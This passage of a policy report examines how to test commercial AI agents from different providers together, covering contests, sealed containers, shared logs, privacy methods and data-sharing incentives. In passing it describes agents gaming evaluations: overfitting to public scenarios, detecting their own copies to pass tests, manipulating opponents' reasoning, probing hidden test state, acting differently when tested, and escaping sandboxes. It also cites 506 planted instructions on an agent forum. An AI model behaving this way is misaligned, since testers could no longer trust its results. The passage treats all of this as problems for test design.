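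*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers made the background agents for a 2023 competition. They specified a behaviour, such as cleaning a shared river only when others are cleaning it, and trained an agent to behave that way. They then watched the agent for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents and rejected it if it didn't behave as specified. A regulator would need a similar check, since a reference merchant meant to haggle hard may give in.

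Teams in the contest could study 22 public scenarios, but their final scores came from 51 hidden ones. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best existing baseline, and some of these eight used hard-coded rules. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the results and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. They also note reports that the winner had hard-coded its strategy for particular worlds. Teams could tune their agents to the four worlds because the organisers had hidden only the unfamiliar agents.

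The 2024 Concordia contest applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted scaffolds, which the organisers all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2. The agents' tasks included haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub and deciding whether to strike. The entries first faced background agents in hidden scenarios, and then the five best entries and a baseline agent played one another.

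The order changed a lot between the two rounds. MegaMind, which had come first against the background agents, had the lowest Elo rating (a system borrowed from chess) of the six in the final, below even the baseline. The agent that had come fourth won the final. A provider that chose its agent by its score against reference agents could therefore end up with one that does badly in a market full of other providers' agents.

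Some of this may be noise, since only 26 Elo points separated the top five entries in the first round, which gives the leader an expected score of about 54 per cent against the fifth. Three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth in the final, although all agreed on the top three. The experiment also used one small model throughout, so the differences came from scaffolds alone.

### Generic and sealed models in power-grid studies

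Engineers who plan electricity grids similarly have to simulate devices whose designs are secret. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries usually connect to the grid through inverters, whose software controls how they respond when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. Manufacturers keep that software secret, so planners simulate a new plant's effect on the grid using either a public generic model or a sealed model, which is a program from the manufacturer that they can run but not read.

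A generic model resembles a reference agent, while a sealed model is closer to running a provider's real agent in a joint test. Matic, in *An Evaluation of Black-Box IBR Modeling Methods*, describes neural networks that learn an inverter's behaviour from measurements at its terminals, and these are equivalent to proxy agents.

*Generic IBR EMT Model* (2023), from the electricity research institute EPRI, recommends using a reasonable generic model to study future grids and existing plants that have no detailed model. The developers of EPRI's model compared its responses with those of commercial inverters. EPRI says sealed models are more accurate but can be difficult to compute.

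Using the wrong model can raise a false alarm. *User-defined vs Generic, Phasor-domain vs EMT* (Shattuck, 2022) presents a connection study for a US grid operator in which a generic model showed instability at a weak point in the grid. The slides also show that the manufacturer's own model closely matched site measurements after changes to a plant's power settings. The slides come from Vestas, a wind turbine maker with an interest in planners using its models. A match during ordinary adjustments doesn't prove that the plant would have stayed stable at the weak point.

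A generic model can also miss a fault. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports that engineers typically test generic models under selected conditions and without protection models, which represent the logic that disconnects equipment to prevent damage. A study that leaves out this logic can't show a plant disconnecting itself during a disturbance. This explains how a generic model could miss a fault, but it isn't a documented case. Similarly, a reference merchant without a fraud filter would never cancel an order halfway, so a provider testing against it wouldn't learn how its shopping agent handles a cancellation.

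Some grid companies therefore require the real software. Idaho Power's *Electromagnetic Transient (EMT) Model Requirements*, for example, call for the actual hardware code for most control and protection features. PNNL adds that the same generic model can differ from one simulation tool to another. A regulator that published only a written description of its reference merchant would run a similar risk, because each provider might build a slightly different merchant. Publishing the program itself would be safer.

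### Who updates the references

In the theory, the regulator can add references without withdrawing earlier approvals. An agent that was future-proof with the old set of references stays future-proof with a larger one, as long as the set of possible agents doesn't change. If the regulator removes or replaces a reference, the agent may no longer be future-proof.

New kinds of agent can also undo an approval. Suppose that no vehicle can brake harder than 6 m/s². With the original reference alone, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.6 seconds is future-proof, because it stops in 52 m and has at least 53 m behind any possible leader. If vehicles like B then arrive, braking at 8 m/s², it has only 45 m. The approved vehicle is no longer safe with every vehicle that passes. Li and colleagues suggest adding references to counter this. That can restore approvals only if the new references favour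 the older vehicles, and adding B would instead make this vehicle fail the test itself.

Approvals should therefore expire after a set time and apply only to the version the provider tested. Li and colleagues note that a single software update can change two million vehicles overnight. For shopping agents, a new model or a new standing instruction would require another test.

Reference agents also go out of date. A merchant that runs on a model from 2024 may negotiate too poorly to expose a weakness that a merchant on a current model would exploit. Keeping the old merchant lets testers compare results across years, while adding a newer one makes the test harder. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) helped expand the Melting Pot suite from about 80 scenarios to more than 250.

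Whoever makes these decisions can favour some providers over others. Using the agents already in the market as references would protect customers who depend on them, but it would force newcomers to follow the incumbents' conventions. A standards body with members from several companies may be more neutral than a marketplace operator that sells its own agents. The grid industry has an example of this arrangement. iTeh's *Generic RMS simulation models of inverter-based generators for power system dynamic analysis* describes a 2025 international specification whose generic models consist of separate blocks with settings users can adjust to match a particular manufacturer's equipment. Reference merchants with adjustable patience, stock and delivery rules would let the regulator cover more conventions without building a new agent for each.

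### How providers might tune to them

If the reference agents are public, providers will train against them. This is harmless if an agent learns a habit that works with everyone, such as asking whether "Friday" means dispatch or delivery, but harmful if it learns only that the reference merchant means dispatch.

Several Concordia teams reported much higher scores in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones, which Smith and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting. Some entries also tried to identify the agents they were facing. One, called Sherlock, looked for likely partners in collusion and changed its strategy depending on whether the test included them. Another tried to detect copies of itself in order to cooperate with them, which could help it pass a test with its own copies without making it any safer with other agents. Both finished in the bottom third, but they show that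 contestants think of such tricks even without a commercial incentive.

A shopping agent could also learn to exploit a weakness in the model behind a reference merchant. One Concordia team designed its agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. An agent that wins low prices this way might look like a good negotiator but do worse against a merchant that runs on a different model.

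The regulator can make tuning harder by changing the references' names, wording and prices for every run, and by running each reference on more than one model. It can also publish some references for practice and keep others for the final test, as both contests did. The hidden references should differ in conventions and tasks as well as wording, since Melting Pot's entrants could tune their agents to the worlds even without seeing the hidden agents.

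But hidden references make private testing harder. If a provider downloads them, it can study them. If the regulator runs them on its own computers, the provider has to connect its agent and let the regulator see every message. A sealed program would be a compromise, as it is for inverters, but a provider could still learn a lot about it by running it thousands of times. The regulator could limit the number of attempts and replace the hidden references after each round.

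## Testing the providers' real agents together

Tests against reference agents don't show what happens when provider A's agent meets provider B's. To find out, the providers have to enter their agents in a shared testbed, where a host runs them together and records what they do. For the towel market, the host could be the marketplace operator or a public institute.

Reid and colleagues argue that some failures, such as tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining, arise only when the parties have genuinely different goals. A tester who writes both sides of a negotiation also decides how much their goals differ. In a joint test, each provider brings an agent it built to serve its own customers.

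Providers can take part by handing over the agent in a sealed container, connecting it to the test from their own servers, or running it privately on a common scenario and sending back only its responses. The table shows what each party sees.

| Form | Host | The agent's own provider | Other providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed container | All messages and payments, and the agent's code unless secure hardware hides it | Whatever the host sends back | Whatever the host sends back |
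| Owner's server | Messages and tool calls that pass through the host's systems | Everything its agent does and receives | Messages sent to their own agents |
| Private runs | The responses that each provider submits | Everything in its own runs, and the combined result | The combined result |

### Agents in sealed containers

A container packages a program with the other software it needs, so it runs the same way on different computers. Provider A puts its scaffold in one and sends it to the host. The host starts every provider's container inside a copy of the marketplace, lets the agents trade, saves the record and deletes the copy. Pommerman, an older contest for game-playing agents, worked similarly. Its *Rules and Submission* required a separate container for each agent. The contest software sent each agent its observations, and the agent replied with an action, so entrants could use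 any programming language.

An ordinary container exposes provider A's secrets, because the host can open it and read the agent's standing instructions. Secure hardware reduces this risk. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read, and can issue a signed statement of which program is running. A would check this statement before sending the key that decrypts its agent. The host would still see the agent's messages and payments, but not how the agent arrived at them. The drawback is that the host couldn't search the program for malicious code.

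The model is harder to package. If A rents its model, the container has to call the model company's servers throughout the test, and A's instructions go out with each call. The host can block every other connection. But if it reads the traffic on this one, it sees the instructions that the secure hardware should hide. If the host doesn't read it, the agent could use the connection to send the contents of the test back to A. A model with downloadable weights can run inside the container, which avoids the problem, but few commercial agents use one.

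The host can stop simulated time while an agent is working, so that no agent loses a sale because its computer is slow. Or it can count each second of work as a second in the market, which is better when speed may matter. Buyers in Microsoft's simulated market strongly favoured the first offer they received, so stopping the clock could hide the advantage of answering quickly.

For slower markets, the host can divide time into days with a fixed order of events, as in the supply-chain league of ANAC, a contest for negotiating software. Each day, the simulator first generates outside contracts and sets storage costs and penalties. The agents then negotiate for perhaps 20 rounds and can read a public bulletin board. Finally, the simulator carries out all the contracts, updates inventories and simulated account balances, and posts the new prices. The 2024 version left out the earlier rules on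 breach of contract and bankruptcy to keep the game simple. A towel-market test would need such rules to show how one merchant's failure spreads to its suppliers.

Between runs, the host has to reset both the market and the agents. An agent that remembers a merchant's lowest price from the last run would bargain unrealistically well. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on a simulated company's business systems, gives each run its own copy of a frozen scenario and removes it afterwards. Before the first question, the software also checks that every simulated system holds exactly the right records. In the towel market, the same check should cover the catalogue, the test accounts and each agent's memory.

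The host can freeze the versions by computing a hash of each container (a short code that changes if anything inside changes) and refusing any container whose hash doesn't match the registered one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes locking the test environment and its tasks in a similar way, and keeping logs complete enough to replay a run and trace a failure. Neither the hash check nor the paper's proposal freezes a rented model.

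Joint logs are simple in this form because every message passes through the host's software and gets its timestamp from the same clock. Containment takes more work because, even without internet access, an agent might attack the testbed or read a neighbouring container. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which people take the place of an agent's model and try to break through the agent's restrictions. A host can run this test before admitting any provider's agent, while the testbed contains only invented orders and accounts.

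### How engineers connect sealed models

Grid planners have long run manufacturers' sealed models in their simulations. Car makers also need to combine other companies' models, because the engine, gearbox and brakes may come from different suppliers, each with its own simulation software and trade secrets. The Functional Mock-up Interface, an open standard first published in 2010, lets them connect these models. Daimler started work on it within a European research project, and the Modelica Association now maintains it.

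A supplier exports its model as a single file containing a program and a description of the model's inputs, outputs and settings. The program is usually compiled so that others can't easily read the equations. In co-simulation, one form of the standard, a central program sets each model's inputs, advances it by a short step, collects its outputs and passes them on. During a step, each model runs its own calculations without any information from the others.

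A testbed for agents could use the same arrangement, but the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose two merchants, A and B, both start at $15 and each undercuts the other's last known price by $1. If they update at the same time, both charge $12 after three rounds. If A always goes first and B sees A's new price before responding, A ends at $10 and B at $9, and B is cheaper after every round. The host should vary the order between runs and report whether the outcome changes. The length of the step matters too, because these merchants would cut prices twice as fast if they exchanged prices every half hour instead of every hour.

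Some models under this standard can save their state and return to it. The central program can then repeat a step that was too long or try several inputs from the same starting point. A host could save a market just before a merchant runs out of towels and replay it with a different delivery date. But the host would have to restore every agent's memory and files, and a language model might still answer differently the second time.

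The standard can't check whether two agents understand each other. A car model's description can specify that a number is a speed in metres per second, but two agents may interpret "by Friday" in a message differently.

### Agents that stay on their owners' servers

In the second form, provider A keeps its agent running where it is and gives the host an address. An agent that supports A2A (Agent-to-Agent) publishes a description of its skills. Other agents can then send it tasks and exchange messages with it without seeing its model or memory. Agents use MCP to reach the tools the host supplies, such as search and payment.

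AgentBeats, a testing platform from the University of California, Berkeley, builds on both protocols. A judge agent contains the test environment, sends tasks to the agent under test, collects the results and calculates the score. With ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, the platform's documentation says a provider might have to adapt its agent ten times for ten tests and end up testing something different from its product.

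However, requiring A2A would exclude most of the products in the AI Agent Index. Reid and colleagues warn that large companies may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently. A host may therefore have to write adapters, and an adapter that changes a message can introduce or hide a mismatch.

The agents run on real time. If the host says that today is Wednesday but the clock on A's server shows Sunday, A's agent may ask for the wrong delivery date. Neither protocol gives agents a shared simulated clock. The host can put the simulated date in every message and supply its own calendar tool, but the scaffold may still read the server's clock. If this causes problems, the test has to run at the speed of the real market.

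Network delays can also determine which merchant makes a sale. The host can collect offers for, say, two seconds and then deliver them in random order. This stops a merchant from winning just because its server is closer, but it also removes the advantage of a sales agent that works faster. Running some tests with this waiting period and some without it would show how much speed matters.

Only the provider can reset its agent's memory, but the host can look for signs that the provider hasn't done so. In one run, a merchant could mention an unusual price, such as $13.37. If the agent brings up the same price in the next run, under a new test account, some memory has survived, but an agent that doesn't mention the price may still remember it.

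Freezing the version also relies on the provider. Suppose five providers each update their agents every 30 days, on unrelated dates, and a test takes a week. The chance that none of them updates during the test is

(23/30)⁵ ≈ 0.26

so about three tests in four would include an update. Providers should keep a separate, fixed copy running for the test. Repeating a few standard tasks, as with a rented model, could still miss a small change.

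The host can create fake shoppers and merchants, with test cards that work only inside the testbed. But A's agent may still have its usual browser and a principal's real card, and could place a real order for forty towels with a shop outside the test. The provider has to disconnect these tools, because the host can't control an agent on someone else's server. The host can only check and limit what passes through its own systems.

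Several companies each hold part of the record of a failure. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key. The companies would then combine the logs, using shared identities for the agents, into a record that shows any later alteration. A signature proves only that the company vouches for its log, not that the logged actions took place. If A's log shows a cancellation at 10:02 and the merchant's shows none, the host's record of the message can show where the message was lost. Only A can find out why its agent cancelled, so the rules should require A to keep the agent's full trace until the investigation ends.

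### Private runs of a common scenario

In the third form, the agents never connect to one another. The host sends every provider the same description of the market, and each provider privately runs its agents on it. The providers return agreed figures, such as the number of orders at each price. The host combines these, works out how prices and stock would change, and sends out the new conditions for another round.

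The Bank of England tested the British financial system this way in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which began in June 2023. About 50 organisations took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, other asset managers and clearing houses. A bank's own stress test usually relies on assumptions about how the rest of the market will behave. The Bank of England wanted to know whether reasonable decisions by many firms could make a shock worse.

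All the firms received the same scenario, a severe market shock lasting ten working days. Each used its own models and judgement to estimate its losses and cash needs, then told the Bank what it would sell or try to borrow. The Bank compared the answers, since one firm's plan to borrow works only if another is willing to lend. In a second round, the firms reconsidered their decisions using what the first round had shown about the others' behaviour.

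The firms didn't have to show their models or positions to one another. The Bank saw their submissions but published combined results, without grading individual firms.

The Bank's final report, from November 2024, found that some funds expected to raise cash in the repo market, where firms borrow against bonds, but banks were less willing to lend than those funds had assumed. No firm could have seen this mismatch from its own plans. The combined plans also put heavy selling pressure on sterling corporate bonds, and that market could have seized up. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension-linked funds had built larger reserves since the 2022 crisis.

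The same method could reveal a shortage of towels. Suppose a merchant with 3,000 towels cuts its price to $12, and each of the four providers reports that its agents would order 1,000. The orders total 4,000, but no provider sees a problem because its own orders are only a third of the stock. In the second round, the host announces that a quarter of the orders will go unfilled. If A's and B's agents respond by ordering twice and planning to cancel the spare order, the total rises to 6,000 and the shortage gets worse.

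The firms in the Bank's exercise had to predict what their staff would do under pressure, whereas an agent provider can run its agent and count how often it takes each action. The provider can do this in hours, while the Bank's exercise took about 17 months from launch to final report.

The clock moves only between rounds, so this form is better for testing a rush to one merchant than a quick exchange of offers. It will miss most misunderstandings and leaks, because no agent reads another's messages. Each provider has to reset its own agents and use the same version in every round. No money passes between participants, so each provider can use its own test accounts. Containment matters only inside each company. The joint log contains only the scenarios and the responses, but each provider could also give the host a hash of its full traces, so that a later check would show whether anyone had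 altered them.

A provider could also run the scenario ten times and send in only the best-looking result. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting results across several random starting points and prompt wordings, with full traces and environment versions. For tests of coding agents, it also recommends disclosing retries and human intervention. The host should set the number of runs in advance and ask for all the results.

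### What the host has to withhold

Providers need some information to enter an agent at all, including the rules, the available tools and the kinds of failure the host is looking for. If they also know that the merchant will run out of towels on the third day, they can write an instruction for that day. The host should therefore keep the following to itself until the test is over:

- the exact events and when they happen
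- which private records it has planted and which messages are traps
- which provider's agent is behind each name in the market
- the state of the simulation, such as demand and stock that a real participant couldn't see.

The agents themselves may look for this information. *Business Arena* (2026), in which models run simulated businesses, starts each test in a fresh, isolated environment and uses file permissions to stop the model from reading the simulation's code, database or hidden state.

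Results can also reveal the test. *AssetOpsBench-Live*, a platform for testing industrial agents, runs the entrants' containers on hidden scenarios. It returns scores and groups of failures, such as repeated steps or actions that don't match the agent's reasoning, but not the full record of the run. A provider can use this feedback to improve its agent without learning the scenario. But the provider might struggle to fix a misunderstanding about "Friday" if the host reports only "failed negotiation".

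Containers make this kind of secrecy practical if the host controls their outside connections. When agents stay on their owners' servers, each provider sees every message its agent receives, so the host should assume that a provider knows a scenario once its agent has faced it. In private runs, the providers have to see the scenario in advance, so the host can hide only the later rounds.

Some hosts also reserve the right to reject entrants. In a preview contest for agents that play unfamiliar games, ARC Prize kept some games private and said it might not run an agent on them if it believed the agent was overfitted to the public ones. That is reasonable for a contest, but a marketplace operator that sells its own agents could use the same power to exclude rivals.

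### Current testbeds and their entrants

So far, the AgentBeats platform has mostly hosted contest entries. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu et al., 2026) reports a five-month open competition in which independent participants entered 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be tested. The paper also describes five ways to run a test, for different needs in openness, privacy and reproducibility. In a separate study of coding agents, the platform's results agreed with published results.

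Berkeley RDI runs the competition, and its newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), describes two phases. Some of the best judge agents from the first phase became the tests for the second, in which entrants built agents to compete on public leaderboards. The winners that Berkeley RDI announced in May 2026 included AgentWhetters, for fixing software on SWE-bench Pro, and Pegasus, for cybersecurity. The platform can support interaction between agents, but an agent can win such a test without interacting with another entrant's agent, so we can infer little from these results about how a market of agents would behave.

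Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is building an arena where agents will interact directly. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA set aside about £10 million for the arena over three years. Under this plan, from March 2026, several agents meet in a live session, each with a task and a security policy, such as a ban on revealing certain data. ARIA wants to plot usefulness and security on the same graph, because an agent could avoid leaks by never communicating, but it would then achieve nothing. Red teams win by making other agents break their policies, and ARIA will enter a baseline agent and a red team of its own.

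The March plan resembles the second form of testbed. ARIA did not want to host agents or impose one protocol or design. It expected attacks on the arena, including agents that break out of their sandbox, fake entrants on the leaderboard, theft of rivals' code and attempts to overload the system. It also wanted to make transcripts and results public at some point, which would help researchers but reveal the scenarios. The option to add or retire challenges every quarter would limit how long entrants could benefit from knowing the scenarios.

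ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a more ambitious project, a physical arena in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It first planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. Anyone in the world may compete, so companies could enter their commercial agents, but the arena has not yet hosted any.

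A testbed can also look more independent than it is. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes eight simulated organisations whose agents run on six frameworks, including OpenAI's and Google's. Each organisation issues its own digital identities and lets only one of its agents contact outsiders. But all eight have the same team of five agents, and the reported runs used only two of the organisations. The experiment can test a security design across frameworks, but no company entered its own agent.

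The US government's standards institute, NIST, ran an earlier pilot that was also named ARIA but is unrelated to the British agency. Outside teams submitted chat applications tuned to the pilot's scenarios, and testers examined them through ordinary use and deliberate attacks. The applications were prepared for the evaluation and interacted with people rather than with one another.

None of these projects has reported a test in which several companies' deployed commercial agents dealt with one another. The Bank of England's exercise involved firms that do business with each other every day, but they submitted their own decisions instead of entering AI agents.

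More testbeds may come from a funding call of up to $10 million, which Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced with four partners, including ARIA. The call's priorities include virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, companies may join projects but not lead them, and each project can receive at most $1 million. That is about enough for a modest testbed, but far less than ARIA has set aside for its arena.

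### What a joint test still leaves out

Joint tests usually involve invented users spending invented money. A real hotel manager expecting guests on Saturday may interrupt the agent, change the order or phone the merchant, while a simulated one may not. Providers also have less to lose in a test, and their agents may behave differently if they detect one. ARIA's use of real sales should bring some consequences, but its contestants will also be competing for prizes. The March plan suggested £250,000 a quarter and a £1 million grand prize for each season, which could encourage risks that a company with regular customers would avoid.

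Some providers will decline to take part. If those that do take part supply 70 per cent of the agents in the market, and agents meet at random, both agents will come from participating providers in only 49 per cent of two-agent encounters (0.7²). For groups of four, the share falls to 24 per cent (0.7⁴). The missing providers may also differ from the rest, since a provider that knows its agent behaves badly has a reason to refuse. The host can use proxies for the missing agents, but should then report encounters involving proxies separately.

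A small test can't always represent a large market. Suppose the live market has 20,000 shopping agents and the testbed has room for 200. If the host divides a merchant's stock of 3,000 towels by the same factor, the merchant has 30, and a single hotel order for 40 would use them all up. If the merchant keeps its full stock, a shortage is almost impossible with so few buyers. The host could make the orders smaller too, but then discounts and delivery charges would no longer work as they do in the real market. The host can instead use containers to run many copies of each agent, as long as someone pays for the models.

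Joint tests are also hard to repeat. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants testbeds to be reproducible so that researchers can compare methods, but a joint test depends on every participant. Even if the host keeps all the containers, one provider's rented model may become unavailable. Agents that run on their owners' servers may change from one day to the next, and a physical arena will have different customers each week. If a deal between provider A's agent and provider B's fails and B then withdraws, A can change its agent and test it with the remaining participants, but it can't check whether the change would have saved that deal.

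## Getting providers to take part and share data

Providers can also help without entering a testbed by sharing records of what their agents have already done. These records would improve every kind of simulation, but they contain trade secrets and customers' private information. A tester should ask for the least sensitive records it needs to answer its question. The table lists these records from least to most sensitive.

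| Records | Example | What they would improve | What they could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | Provider A's agents placed 40,000 orders in March, 70 per cent of them on one model | The estimated population mix | A's market share and its model supplier |
| Version histories | A changed its standing instructions on 3 March | The match between the tested version and the one in use | When and how often A changes its product |
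| Failure reports | An agent paid twice after a late reply | The choice of failures to simulate, and their assumed rates | Weaknesses that attackers or lawyers could use |
| Interaction traces | Every message and action in one negotiation | Proxy agents, and checks on simulated behaviour | A's tools, instructions and bargaining strategy |
| User records | The hotel chain's past orders, budgets and corrections | Simulated users, and tests for leaks | Customers' private information |

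Even the least sensitive records, such as how many agents a provider runs on each model, can change a result. In the earlier example of ten shopping agents on two models, moving one agent to the other model raised the chance of failure from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Providers could show which case applies by reporting these counts, without revealing how their agents work.

Version histories help explain sudden changes. If unfilled orders double on 4 March and A updated its agent the day before, a tester would first rerun the simulation with A's old version. If B updated its agent on the same day as A, either update could be the cause.

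Testers can learn from failure reports about rare events missing from their own observations. As with proxy agents, 300 encounters without a double payment can't rule out a rate of 1 in 100. If provider A has handled 3 million orders and found 300 double payments, the rate is about 1 in 10,000. The report has to include the number of orders and how A looked for failures, since a provider that checks only a tenth of its orders will miss most failures.

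Companies that pool their reports can also spot an attack that none of them would recognise alone. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents that read the posts. One actor had posted 60 duplicates. A company whose agent obeyed such a post might see only one odd request in its logs and dismiss it.

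Traces show how an agent behaves in situations that a tester wouldn't think to create. Some scaffolds make traces less sensitive. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work only with placeholders for details such as a customer's number or date of birth, while separate software fills in the real values for authorised recipients. A trace from such an agent would contain fewer names to remove but still show how the agent bargains.

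User records would show how real people interrupt and correct their agents. A can't use these records freely, because the hotel chain and its staff also have rights over them. Many leak tests can use invented files instead.

### Contracts, custodians and secure rooms

The simplest arrangement is a contract between one provider and one tester. It can specify which records the provider will share, who may see them, when they must be deleted and who approves publication. But four providers and five research groups would need 20 contracts to cover every pairing, and if provider A's contract forbids combining its records with anyone else's, the tester can't study how A's agents affect provider B's. A provider with a veto over publication can also hold back the worst results.

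If a third party, such as a university or a public institute, holds the data, each provider and each research group signs only one agreement, so nine are enough. The third party can join the providers' records and standardize their definitions. But all four providers have to trust it, and one theft or court order could expose all their records.

In a secure environment, researchers analyse the records on a guarded computer system but can't copy them. Staff check every result before it leaves. National statistics offices have long given researchers access to tax and census records this way. This is awkward for simulation because a proxy agent fitted to traces may reproduce passages from them, so staff might refuse to release it. The tester would then have to run the whole simulation inside the environment, where a rented model may be unavailable.

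Federated computation leaves the records with the providers. Each provider runs the same calculation on its own records and sends only the answer. Providers can hide even their individual answers by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total. Every pair of providers agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Here A and B agree on 500, A and C on 300, and B and C on 200:

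| Provider | Double payments | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +500 and +300 | 920 |
| B | 45 | −500 and +200 | −255 |
| C | 80 | −300 and −200 | −420 |
| Total | 245 | 0 | 245 |

The tester learns that there were 245 double payments, but not how many each provider had. (Real systems use much larger random numbers.) But the tester can't look at individual cases, so if B counts a refund followed by a new payment as a double payment, the total will be wrong and nobody will notice. The tester also has to know in advance what to count, which is hard when the aim is to find unfamiliar failures.

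### Differential privacy

Totals can still expose individuals. If a provider publishes the number of double payments before and after the hotel chain leaves, the difference reveals how many the hotel chain had. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each published result.

Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one user's data, and let M be the procedure that turns records into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

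Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including the hotel chain's records can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely as it would be without them. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the hotel chain was in the data.

For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If one user can change the count by at most Δ, the standard deviation of the noise has to be

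√2 × Δ / ε

With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 2.8. Noise of that size hardly matters if A reports 3,000 double payments, but it makes a count of 3 unreliable. A true count of 3 has about an 11 per cent chance of coming out as zero or less, and a true count of zero has the same chance of coming out as 3 or more.

A large customer makes this worse. If one user can add up to 20 double payments, the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 57. That is only 2 per cent of a count of 3,000, but nearly twice a count of 30. A could keep the noise small by counting each user at most once. The tester would then get a good estimate of how many users had the problem, but a poor one of how often it happened.

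Repeated releases also weaken privacy, because their ε values add up. Ten counts at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 5, which is a very weak guarantee (e⁵ is about 148). To keep the combined ε at 0.5, A would have to publish each count at ε = 0.05, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 28 even if each user adds at most 1 to the count.

All this protects users but not the provider's secrets. If A reports 3,000 double payments, give or take 3, its rivals learn almost exactly how often A's agent fails. The same method could hide a whole company's contribution to a joint total, but if one provider can add 1,000 failures, the noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 2,800, which makes a total from only four providers useless. Masks work better here because they hide each provider's number without changing the total.

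### Joining records across companies

None of these calculations can reconstruct an encounter between two providers' agents if each company analyses only its own half. Someone has to match the halves before adding any noise.

Companies' records of the same purchase are hard to match. A's log may list the hotel chain's purchase under a session number, while the merchant uses an order number and the payment company uses a transaction number. If three hotels bought forty towels that morning, the quantity doesn't identify the order. The time may not either, since two agents can exchange several messages in a second and the companies' clocks may differ by more than a second. One company may also delete its logs after 30 days, before another has noticed a problem.

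Customers' email addresses could link the records, but sharing them would expose the customers. Replacing each address with its hash gives little protection, because a merchant with a list of likely addresses can hash them and look for matches.

Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain, meaning that nobody can trace an outcome back through the companies that contributed to it. Their remedy, as in a joint test, is for each company to sign its own segment of a common log and for the agents to share an identity system. That system has to tie every agent to a principal that any counterparty can check. Otherwise, a reconstructed record may point to an agent that belongs to none of the participants.

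For the towel order, A's agent and the merchant's agent might first exchange identities and agree on one reference number for the encounter. Both agents attach the number to every message and action. At the end of the day, each company signs its segment and sends a hash of it to the common log, but keeps the full segment on its own systems. If the order goes wrong, an investigator asks both companies for the segments with that number and checks them against the hashes to see whether they were changed later.

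The investigator can also compare the two halves. If A left out a message before signing, the merchant's segment should still contain it. But this works only for messages between A and the merchant. If A omitted an internal step, such as a discarded warning about the delivery date, no other company's log would reveal the gap.

Reid and colleagues also describe taint tracing, which labels each piece of information with its source and passes the label on at every step. An investigator could then trace an error, such as a wrong delivery date, back to the merchant's catalogue or a third company's shipping tool. Every scaffold along the way has to preserve the labels, and one that rewrites messages may lose them.

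The main obstacle may be organisational. Large companies build their own identity systems, and Reid and colleagues note that no institution is clearly responsible for the layer needed to connect them.

### Why providers refuse

Providers have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since a rival could use their traces to imitate their agents. Similar worries have delayed outside evaluations of models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. These worries are hard to resolve because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of a model's risks.

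A failure report can also become evidence in court. In November 2026, California cited 80 incidents when it sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A provider's lawyers may therefore conclude that writing fewer reports is safer.

Bad publicity can hurt the company that checks its agent more carefully. If companies A and B each have 100 double payments, but A finds 90 and B finds 10, A's agent will look nine times worse.

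Competition law is a particular problem for tests of prices. Rivals that exchange current prices or pricing plans may break the law even if their purpose is to study collusion. A third party can reduce the risk by collecting the data itself and releasing only old, combined figures. For surveys in health care, the American authorities once had a rule of thumb that the data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five companies, none of which supplied over a quarter of any figure. They withdrew the rule in 2023, and the four providers in the towel market would have been too few to meet it.

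Finally, everyone benefits from shared records, including providers that share nothing. Suppose there are four providers, sharing costs each of them $100,000, and sharing one provider's records saves each of the four $40,000 in testing. If all four share, each saves $160,000 and comes out $60,000 ahead. But a provider that withholds its records while the others share saves $120,000 and pays nothing. Each provider does better by withholding, so none of them shares.

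### What could change their minds

Mutual disclosure changes this calculation by letting only providers that share use the results. A provider that withholds then gets nothing, while one that joins the other three gains $60,000. The scheme needs at least three members to benefit them. With two, each would save $80,000 but lose $20,000 overall, while with three, each would gain $20,000. Providers could therefore promise to share once two others have signed. Urgent warnings should still go to non-members, because withholding a fraud alert from a provider would mostly hurt its customers.

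Aviation offers a precedent for easing providers' fear of liability. Since 1976, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers and removed the details that identify them. The aviation regulator can't use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A body that collected reports about AI agents would need a similar promise from regulators, and customers might still sue providers.

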